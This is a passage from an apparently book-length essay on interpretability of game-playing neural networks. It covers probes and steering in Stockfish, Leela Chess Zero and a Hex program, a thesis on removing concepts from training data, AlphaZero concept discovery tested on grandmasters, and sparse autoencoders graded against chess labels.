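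The network could have inherited the other terms from the formula only through its training targets. By version 14.1, the formula's influence had passed through several generations of networks, with searches, game results and Leela's evaluations added along the way. The Shapley values can't show whether the network and the formula agree on passed pawns because of that influence or because passed pawns help win games.

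We also can't find the inherited part by comparing these results with AlphaZero's. The r² of 0.75 for AlphaZero measures how well a probe recovers Stockfish 8's total from AlphaZero's activations, while the 0.749 for Stockfish 14.1 measures how well the formula's terms predict the score from Stockfish's own network. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, and the positions and versions of the formula also differ.

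A direct test would be to train two copies of Stockfish's network on the same positions, one using scores from searches with the old formula and the other using Leela's scores. Both would need to start from the same random weights, without the formula's material values built in. Researchers could then predict each network's output from the thirteen terms. If the terms explained 85% of the variance in the first network and 75% in the second, the ten-point difference would come from training on the formula's scores. The experiment should be quick, since Stockfish's developers say their training program produces a high-quality network in a couple of hours.

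Until someone runs that test, the low result for king safety is more informative than the high one for material. Learning from the old formula should make a network agree with it more, which can explain why the two evaluators value a rook similarly but can't easily explain why they disagree about an exposed king.

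## Whether networks use what the probes find: Leela Chess Zero and Hex

A probe can read pawn shelter perfectly from a network that never uses it to choose a move, as in the invented king-safety example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such unused information as a possible leftover from earlier processing. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations, the position or the training data, and see what happens to the output.

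*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with changing activations in image networks that count objects. These networks have activations for each patch of the image and another set that summarises the whole image and produces the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations of patches with objects changed the answer, although a probe could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, a probe decoded the count accurately from the same patches, but changing their activations had no effect on the answer, apparently because the network no longer passed their information to the summary.

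*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in the language model Gemma 2, using a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers split the model's activations into thousands of learned features, then ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's answers. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

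### Puzzles that the last layer gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in Leela Chess Zero, in a study they first posted in August 2025 and have since revised. The version of Leela's network they studied is a transformer, which keeps separate activations for each square and passes information between squares. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, with 768 activations per square. Like AlphaZero's network, it outputs move probabilities and a forecast of the game's result.

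They used the logit lens, a method from research on language models, to see which move a middle layer would choose. It skips the contributions of the remaining layers and sends the middle layer's activations to the part of the network that assigns probabilities to moves. The resulting moves make sense as chess. In a tournament between layers, playing strength rose from 351 Elo at the input stage to 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2,268.

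Progress toward the solution is less regular in individual puzzles. In one, the solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The sacrifice is the top choice at layer 6, with 27% of the probability. The top choice is a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10 and a rook move at layer 12, but the full network gives the sacrifice 88%.

In other puzzles, the solution ranks first in a middle layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 among about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, counting only hard ones in which the network could also continue correctly after the first move. The solution sacrifices material in 87% of these forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 46%. In 68%, the network plays a quiet move instead. The change usually happens very late, since the solution still ranks first halfway through the last layer in 63%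 of the puzzles.

Leela evidently uses look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles too, but something in the last layer outweighs it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela represents the best moves to come and that its choice of move depends on them. Sandmann and colleagues repeated their tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. One test cuts a single connection, which carries information about the player's next move to the square where the current move lands. Among puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the solution on top at layer 13, cutting this connection removed the solution from the top in 29.9% of cases. Cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network did so in 9.8%.

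Leela's training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. The network learns to predict how often a search will try each move, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the solution. These positions probably never came up in training, and the last layer seems to apply a pattern that works well in other positions. In puzzles that the full network solves, layer 13 ranks the right move first only 77% of the time, so the last layer usually helps.

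### Scoring a layer's moves with Stockfish's terms

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the habit was a preference for safe moves. To measure safety they used Stockfish 8's terms. For each legal move m, they computed the change in a term c from the position before the move to the position after it. They then averaged these changes, using a layer's own move probabilities as weights:

Δc(layer) = Σ π(m) × Δc(m)

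Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. They call the result the layer's concept preference.

One example is the term for the opponent's threats, measured in hundredths of a pawn. All terms are scored from the point of view of the player to move, so threats against that player are negative and a move that removes some of them gives a positive change. Suppose the term is −50 and the player has only three legal moves.

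| Move | Threats after the move | Change | Probability at layer 13 | Probability at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice | −80 | −30 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Knight retreat | −10 | +40 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pawn move | −50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The concept preference at layer 13 is 0.6 × (−30) + 0.3 × 40 = −6. At the final layer it is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.7 × 40 = 22. On average, layer 13's choice slightly increases the threats and the final layer's choice reduces them.

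This calculation uses no probe and doesn't show whether any activation represents threats. The final layer might select the retreat only because it keeps the knight, and the drop in threats would then be a side effect.

Sandmann and colleagues computed these preferences for 10,000 positions from games between computers. The early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats or expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the network put increasing weight on protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The preferences for these four terms were close together by the end, so the later layers were more defensive than the earlier ones, but not purely defensive. The trend across layers is better evidence than the levels, which the researchers warn against comparing between terms because many terms are zero in many positions.

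### Steering the network towards risk

A trend can't show that the preference for safety causes the mistakes. To test whether it does, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network, meaning they pushed its activations in a direction that makes it choose riskier moves.

They found the direction by calculating how a small change in the activations would change the full network's concept preference. The three-move example shows the idea. The network gives each move a score z and makes its probability proportional to eᶻ. A small increase in one move's score changes the concept preference at a rate of

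π(m) × (Δc(m) − Δc(layer))

At the final layer this is 0.2 × (−30 − 22) = −10.4 for the sacrifice, 0.7 × (40 − 22) = 12.6 for the retreat and 0.1 × (0 − 22) = −2.2 for the pawn move. To make the network respond less to threats, we change the scores in the opposite direction. If we use a tenth of these amounts, the sacrifice's score rises by 1.04, the retreat's falls by 1.26 and the pawn move's rises by 0.22. The probabilities become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, so the sacrifice is now the top choice.

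Sandmann and colleagues traced the effect further back, to the activations of each layer. They averaged it over all 64 squares of 10,000 ordinary positions, which gave a single list of 768 numbers for each term and layer. They scaled this list to length 1 and changed the activations on every square in the same way:

h′ = h + α × H × v

Here h stands for a square's activations, v for the direction, H for the typical length of the activations at that layer and α for the strength. Setting α = −0.5 makes the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and changes the activations by half their typical length. That is a large change for a method based on the effect of small ones. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives some evidence that such effects can extend to larger changes. It reports that move probabilities changed almost in proportion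 to the strength of learned features, with an average correlation of 0.96, though those features came from the network itself rather than from Stockfish's terms.

Steering against the opponent-threats term at layer 13, just before the last layer, had the strongest effect. It raised the share of 10,000 puzzles that the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Because the researchers tried many steering strengths, they chose the best one on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. With the strength fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it.

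Steering restored solutions that the last layer had dropped, and it also solved puzzles that no layer had solved. Without steering, the network failed 1,144 of the 10,000 puzzles. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among these, meaning those whose solutions the last layer had dropped, and 34.4% of the ones that no layer had solved. Since the gains totaled 519 puzzles, about 450 of the failed puzzles must have been forgotten and about 700 never solved by any layer. About 280 of the gains therefore came from the first group and 240 from the second. Steering seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which suits puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices or forcing moves. It is doubtful that steering would also help in ordinary games, and a match between the steered and unsteered networks would be a good test.

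Steering early in the network gave more direct evidence about the last layer. Increasing the weight on the enemy king's vulnerability at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%, although the network then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that steering recovered, the middle layers behaved much as before. About three quarters of the improvement in the right move's odds arose in the last layer, so steering mostly weakened the effect that had pushed the solution down.

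### What the Stockfish terms contributed

Sandmann and colleagues compared steering with the terms to steering with 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. The safety terms did substantially better. But this is a weak control, because they derived the terms' directions from their effect on the network's moves, whereas a random direction may hardly affect the moves. A stronger control would be to assign a random number to every position, derive a direction from those numbers by the same method and steer with that.

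The other Stockfish terms, all reported in the appendix, are a fairer comparison than random directions. Many terms unrelated to safety also beat the random directions, but their effects were smaller and less consistent across layers. When the procedure could choose any term, layer and strength, it picked a safety term in all 200 splits, and opponent threats at layer 13 in 180 of them. Three of the four safety terms reached 91.8–92.4% at their best layers. The player's own king safety, which may be the term people most readily associate with safe play, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

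Steering with a term might work only because the term marks a type of move. If sacrifices usually increase the opponent's threats, for example, steering against the threats term could indirectly push the network toward sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 terms separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Terms that separated these moves well also tended to steer well, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13. But the two threats terms and the enemy king's vulnerability steered better than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other terms. The player's own king safety was only slightly better than predicted.

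This makes it unlikely that move types explain everything, though with so few terms it doesn't rule out some other property that the three share. Steering with a simple label for forcing moves would be a more direct test. If it recovered as many puzzles as the threats term, there would be little reason to use threats to describe the last layer's behavior.

None of these experiments shows that Leela represents threats as Stockfish defines them. A steering direction exists for any quantity that differs between moves, whether or not the network computes it. The researchers call Stockfish's terms proxies because they don't know how the network represents safety, and they say its features likely don't correspond exactly to Stockfish's. They also studied the causes of forgetting in only one network, although forgotten puzzles appear in several others. They don't know how the last layer implements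 its preference.

The terms don't have to be correct for this purpose. A threats term that counts harmless attacks can still work if it separates the quiet moves Leela plays from the sacrifices it should play. We would need a more accurate label to test whether a network understands threats. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe-looking moves contributes to Leela's mistakes, but much weaker evidence about the particular quantities Stockfish's programmers chose.

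### Testing whether a Hex player acts on a concept

Another way to test whether a network uses a concept is to leave the network unchanged and construct positions in which a player needs that concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They studied a program trained like AlphaZero that plays on a 9×9 board.

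Their nine concepts come from guides for new players and, unlike Stockfish's king safety, are facts about the game. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. Other concepts describe cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell, for example, can't affect the result whichever player takes it.

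Lovering and colleagues tested whether the network encodes a concept by training linear probes on 2,500 boards per concept and comparing them with probes on boards whose cells they had scrambled. They then tested whether the program acts on the concept, using 100 boards on which the player wins by making the right reply and loses otherwise. For a bridge, the opponent plays into one of the two cells, and the program has to take the other. For dead cells, the program passes the test if it doesn't fill the cell during the rest of the game.

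By the end of training, the probes detected the connecting patterns well and the program used these patterns to win. The probes were less accurate for the cells that nobody should fill, and the program wasted moves on these cells in about 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the outcome. So a concept can be provably correct and useful to people but have little value to a program rewarded only for winning.

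The program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search started passing the tests first, and the network's own choice of move started passing them later. This suggests that the search discovers a pattern and the network then learns it by imitating the search. Someone who probed only the network partway through training could therefore conclude that the program lacked a concept it was already using to win games.

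Passing a test doesn't show that the program used the information the probe found. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. They also note that a program could pass all the tests of connecting patterns by following the broader rule of interrupting an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain. Pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the details matter. Steering could link the probe results to the test results if pushing the activations away from the probe's direction for a bridge made the program miss the reply, and pushing them in other directions didn't.

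### Hiding a concept from the training data

In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) asks whether a high probe score means that a concept is important to a network. Pálsson chose six concepts and, for each, trained a copy of Stockfish 15.1's network only on positions where the concept was absent. Each copy then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the positions. Pálsson measured each concept's importance by the loss in playing strength.

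| Concept missing from training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Pálsson included the five dark-square pawns as a concept that should be useless, and its loss of 1.8 is within the margin of error. The other losses seem to come from the intended gaps in the networks' knowledge. One network had never seen a position where only one side had a queen, and it valued a queen at about half a pawn less than normal. Another had never seen the advantage of two bishops, and it put a lower value on the second bishop.

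Pálsson then probed the network that had trained on everything. The accuracy of a linear probe correlated with the Elo losses at 0.69, which Pálsson calls moderate. The probe was most accurate for the queen and least accurate for the dark-square pawns, but the order in between was unreliable. Its accuracy was almost the same for the pair of bishops as for the pair of knights, even though the bishops were worth twice as much Elo.

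With only six concepts, even "moderately correlated" is uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. Pálsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from its probe accuracy, using a fit to the other five concepts. Probe accuracy hardly helped, since the average error was 9.6 points and guessing the average loss of the other five would give an error of 10.2.

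Pálsson predicted importance much better by subtracting the probe's accuracy on the network that had never seen the concept from its accuracy on the normal network. For a small neural-network probe, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with importance and cut the prediction error to 3.7 points. For a linear probe, the correlation was 0.83. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, which takes much less computation, didn't help. The successful comparison requires retraining the network without the concept, and anyone who has done that in chess can measure the concept's importance directly by playing games. The comparison would be more useful in fields without such a direct test, provided that the result holds for more than six concepts.

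The thesis also gives an example of a linear probe missing information that a network clearly uses. Pálsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers had to encode whether White had a queen. As training continued, the reconstructed positions showed this more clearly, but a linear probe became worse at reading it from the 32 numbers. A neural-network probe followed the improvement much better. A low linear score for one of Stockfish's terms could have the same cause, especially in a small network that must store a lot of information in few activations.

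However, Pálsson's method is hard to apply to those terms. A researcher can train a network without any positions in which only one side has a queen, but Stockfish's formula gives almost every position a king-safety score, and a network can't learn chess from the few positions without one.

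## Chess concepts found without the engineers' list

Pálsson's six concepts, like the terms of Stockfish's formula, were ideas that chess players already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, argue that research of this kind can find only part of what a strong program knows. In their view, most interpretability research covers only what humans and machines both know, and they want to find what only the machine knows. Their example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

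Probes can only test for concepts that people have already named, which is a more serious problem than the lists being too short. Suppose a network uses 1,000 features, people have names for 200 of them, and probes for all 200 get a perfect score of 1. The results look like a complete account of the network, but they would be the same if the other 800 features did not exist. A longer list helps only as far as people can think of new entries, and they are least likely to think of the features that make the network stronger than any human. Most of AlphaZero's concept scores stopped rising halfway through the network, which gives some reason to worry that the lists miss such features.

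Old labels can lead to something new, so the argument goes slightly too far if it rules this out. A probe's errors can point to concepts that its labels don't cover. For AlphaZero, the largest residuals involved queens that were about to be captured. But McGrath and colleagues could interpret those errors only because chess players already know what a recapture is.

### From two lines of play to a vector

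Schut and colleagues, including several of the researchers who probed AlphaZero, first posted their alternative as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it inside the network as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, with most weights set to zero.

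To find such a list, they use AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rates others lower. The researchers put the positions along both kinds of line through the network and look for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a rejected line. The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. The researchers compare the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different steps, and they skip pairs of lines that the search rates about equally.

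A list of zeros satisfies every inequality in the formula as written and has the smallest possible weight, but it is a useless solution. In practice, the left side presumably has to exceed the right by some margin. An invented layer with three activations and a margin of 1 illustrates this.

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
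| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, −1) |

A weight of 0.5 on the first activation and zero on the others gives differences of 1 and 1.5, and no other set of weights with so small a total reaches the margin at both steps. The candidate concept is whatever the first activation tracks.

The search from one position probably supplies far fewer comparisons than a layer has activations, so some list of weights will almost always fit them, even if AlphaZero chose its line for no interesting reason. Finding a vector is therefore very little evidence of a concept, and the researchers have to get that evidence from what they do next.

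### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues looked for vectors where they thought new concepts were most likely. They chose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. To choose the layers, they ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations. In layer 19, the positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from the human games 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. In the raw inputs, they were nearly equal, at 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans.

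The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collect example positions in which the preferred line satisfies the inequalities. As the student, they use the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matches the final version's in less than 20% of the examples. They train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They train a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

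This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. For the concepts the researchers show, the student learned as much about the concept from fifty passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The student also beat the second student on random positions, so part of the benefit probably came from the examples being more instructive in general, regardless of the concept they shared.

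The second filter measures novelty. The researchers find the main directions of the activations in human games and in AlphaZero's games, and try to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

If the errors are 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty is 0.08. A vector passes only if its novelty is positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates survived both filters.

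The second filter is weaker than its name suggests. The vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games whether or not they contain anything new. Extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass would show how large this effect is. The human directions also describe how AlphaZero's network responds to human positions, not what the players understood. The filter could accept an idea as new when a grandmaster knows it but rarely gets to use it. It could also reject an idea as old because it appears in a human game, even if neither player noticed it.

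### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to people. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each a different set of three or four concepts. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last rounds and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

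| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error should be at least about 0.32, unless the researchers calculated it in some other way. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement. Counting gains and losses without their sizes gives weaker evidence, since chance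 alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time.

The larger problem is that the researchers describe no control group for the grandmasters, although they had one for the student network. They acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but think that players of this class are less susceptible to such priming. Even a crude form of it could produce a similar score. Suppose each puzzle has three plausible moves and AlphaZero always rejects the most natural one. A player who learned only to distrust the natural move, and then guessed between the other two, would solve half the puzzles, close to the 47% the grandmasters reached. For a fair control, other grandmasters could study the same number of surprising AlphaZero moves that share no concept, and then solve the same final puzzles.

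The puzzles are better evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move matters because White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn move has made Black's king vulnerable, but it would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

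But it is hard to say what the concept is. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element in their two main examples may not be immediately clear. One is this queen sacrifice, and the other is a slow regrouping followed by a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Both plans are impressive, but that doesn't show that a single idea connects them.

### Breaking activations into parts

Schut and colleagues began with AlphaZero's plans. Other methods begin with the activations and look for a small number of recurring patterns. McGrath and colleagues tried one of them, non-negative matrix factorisation, alongside their probes. It approximates a table of activations Z as the product of two smaller tables:

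Z ≈ W × F

Each row of F is a pattern of activations, called a factor, and W records how strongly each factor is present in each case. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so factors can add up but can't cancel each other, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The researchers found multiple factors in AlphaZero that they could interpret, and took them as further evidence that the network encodes concepts people can understand. A factor that nobody could interpret might be an idea unknown to humans or a by-product of the method, and we can't determine which from the factorisation alone.

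A sparse autoencoder allows many more patterns but lets only a few of them be active at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction in the activations, each f is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. The f's can't be negative, and training penalises large ones, so most of them are zero for any given input. A layer with 512 activations might have 4,096 or 8,192 features. Ideally, each feature will stand for one thing, whereas a single activation often responds to several unrelated things.

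*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* applies a related method to Leela. Its sparse replacement layers imitate the calculations of two parts of the network, one that processes each square separately and one that passes information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing. The average rating was 4.15 for features from the first part, 3.73 for features from the second, and 2.05 for the network's own individual activations.

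The method can also turn up things that nobody was looking for. In one position, White can give checkmate with a queen capture, but Leela assigns that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The study attributes this to features that overestimate how much White depends on a defensive pawn. A probe for Stockfish's king-safety score could at most have shown that something was wrong with the evaluation.

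### Naming and grading what was found

People still use existing chess terms to describe the discovered concepts. To explain these concepts, Schut and colleagues computed a graph linking them to known ones, including Stockfish's terms. The concept with the queen sacrifice was linked to space and to recaptures. They admit that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, and suggest that a new concept may need a new term.

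The Leela features have the same difficulty. The researchers looked at the squares where a feature was most active, named the feature, and wrote a rule in ordinary chess terms to check the name. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of rule-fitting squares where the feature is active.

| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
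| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Mate threat by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The knight feature's name describes it exactly. The mate-threat feature activates in only 10% of the cases that fit its rule, and a third of its activity falls outside the rule. The researchers suggest that recall is low because several features may share one broad concept, making the rule broader than any of them. That is plausible, but it means that the name describes the rule better than the feature. Anything new in this feature would be in what distinguishes the 10% of threats it responds to from the rest.

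In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this kind of comparison to grade sparse autoencoders. They studied language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Their chess list has 768 properties for which piece stands on which square, and a second set for concepts such as checks, pins and forks. They chose the second set using their own knowledge of chess and the AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues, whose choices therefore also affected the autoencoders' grades.

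For each property g in the list G, they find the feature that detects it best. The coverage is the average of these best scores:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ max F₁(feature, g)

F₁ combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both P and R are high. The maximum is taken over all features and over several thresholds for counting a feature as active. In an invented example, an autoencoder has four features and the list has three properties.

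| Feature | Knight on f3 | Pin | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The coverage is (0.9 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.8. If feature 4 tracks a real plan that no chess book describes, deleting it still leaves the coverage at 0.8, so an autoencoder that learned this feature scores the same as one that didn't.

Coverage also undervalues features that combine several listed properties. If a feature is active exactly when White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and 40% of the positions with the knight also have the pawn, its precision for the knight is 1 but its recall is 0.4, so its F₁ is 0.57. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also measure how well the board can be reconstructed from all features with a precision of at least 95%, whatever their recall. On the piece positions, their best chess autoencoders reached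 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. Linear probes reached 0.98 on both.

They acknowledge that these measures depend on researchers' preconceptions. The individual results also need a baseline. The best coverage for whether the player to move has a queen was 0.96, but an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights reached 0.93, probably because the number of moves played is already a good predictor. For check, the figures were 1.00 and 0.13. Even that large difference doesn't prove that the network works out checks from the board, since the text of a chess game usually marks a check with a plus sign.

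### Do deep layers leave human concepts behind?

If a network develops its own concepts, familiar ones might become harder to find in its later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report this pattern in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They took six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions. The labels come from human experts rather than a program's formula. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but mostly between 50% and 65% at layer 15, where random guessing would give 50%.

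Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. They conclude that the network's deeper layers "think like aliens" and that it relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts.

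The evidence for this is thin. The paper describes the Chess960 drops as 10–20%, but in percentage points its results range from 1.5 to 11.7, and only four of the 18 comparisons exceed 10. If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of more than nine points. Different experts labelled the two collections, so some of the drop could come from their judging differently what counts as, say, control of the centre. And a probe that fails to transfer may have learned something specific to ordinary chess even if the network did not.

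Probes trained only on Chess960 were even less accurate for several concepts. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions may be inherently harder for the network to interpret. This could be true, since the network plays much worse in Chess960, but these probes also had far fewer examples to learn from.

A probe can lose considerable accuracy for reasons unrelated to the network's concepts. Two of the three probes use only the activations at the place where the network evaluates its chosen move, while the third uses the activations at all 79 places in the input. The third could in principle copy the logistic regression and ignore the other activations, so it should do at least as well, but on ordinary chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower. The activations contained the information, but the probe failed to extract it, presumably because of its training or the small number of examples.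 A similar failure could account for a good part of the 15 to 30 point decline from early to deep layers.

The decline may also occur simply because deep layers have to produce a move and discard information they no longer need, as AlphaZero's later blocks may do with the plain material count. A low score for a knight outpost doesn't show what replaced that concept or whether a person would find the replacement strange. An encoding probe could at least measure whether familiar concepts explain a smaller share of the activity in deep layers than in early ones. Lomasov and colleagues report no scores for the raw input or an untrained network, which would show whether training contributed even to the early layers' 85%.

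*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives a counterexample to any general rule that human ideas belong to shallow layers. Maia-3 imitates human players and takes their Elo rating as an input, so the same weights can play at any level. Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. When the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for a knight fork, one of the most familiar tactics in chess, increased by 0.88 of a layer, out of eight. The shift was smaller for other moves, but it occurred even for blunders, so only part of it is specific to forks. Maia-3 also learned from human games, which makes it more likely to retain human concepts.

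### The case for keeping the old labels

Methods that don't use labels still depend on their designers' assumptions about concepts. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept is a sparse, linear direction and that one concept explains a plan, and they acknowledge that both assumptions may cause them to miss some concepts. The factorisation only allows patterns to be added together, not subtracted. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of a few features whether or not the network works that way, and its designer chooses how many features it has. These assumptions are less restrictive than a list of Stockfish's terms, but a method will still miss a concept that violates its assumptions.

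Labels for known concepts are also the best available check on the new methods. Schut and colleagues tested their procedure on known concepts before looking for unknown ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on the usual measures, which need no labels, but the larger ones did better on coverage and reconstruction, which use them. Without labels for the pieces, nobody could have measured the gap between 0.48 for the autoencoders and 0.98 for the probes. The network clearly encoded where the pieces stood, but the autoencoders had failed to give each piece and square a feature of its own.

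Even the search for M − H needs a record of H, so the novelty filter uses human games. The bias argument is a good reason not to treat a list of old features as a complete description of a network. The list is still worth keeping, because a method that can't recover a pin or a fork is unlikely to recover a subtler idea that has no name.

It would be better to hide the list until the search is over. Researchers could run an unsupervised method on a trained network and on an untrained copy, and only then check how many of, say, 100 known concepts it had found in each. If it found 90 in the trained network and 10 in the copy, the unfamiliar features it found in the trained network would deserve serious attention. The method would probably find less than 90% of unnamed concepts, since people tend to name the simple ones first. Researchers would still have to test each unfamiliar feature, for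 example by checking whether steering with it changes the network's moves, or whether puzzles that illustrate it help grandmasters more than an equal number of unrelated puzzles.

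## Image networks measured against edge filters, SIFT and HOG

Researchers need a probe to look for king safety in a chess network because most of the network's weights act on activations that nobody has labelled. An image network's first-layer weights act on pixels, so we can print them as small pictures and compare them directly with filters that engineers designed. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gives this as the reason people often look at first-layer weights and rarely at later ones.

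### A Gabor filter

The usual comparison is with the Gabor filter, a patch of weights with light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides. One version is

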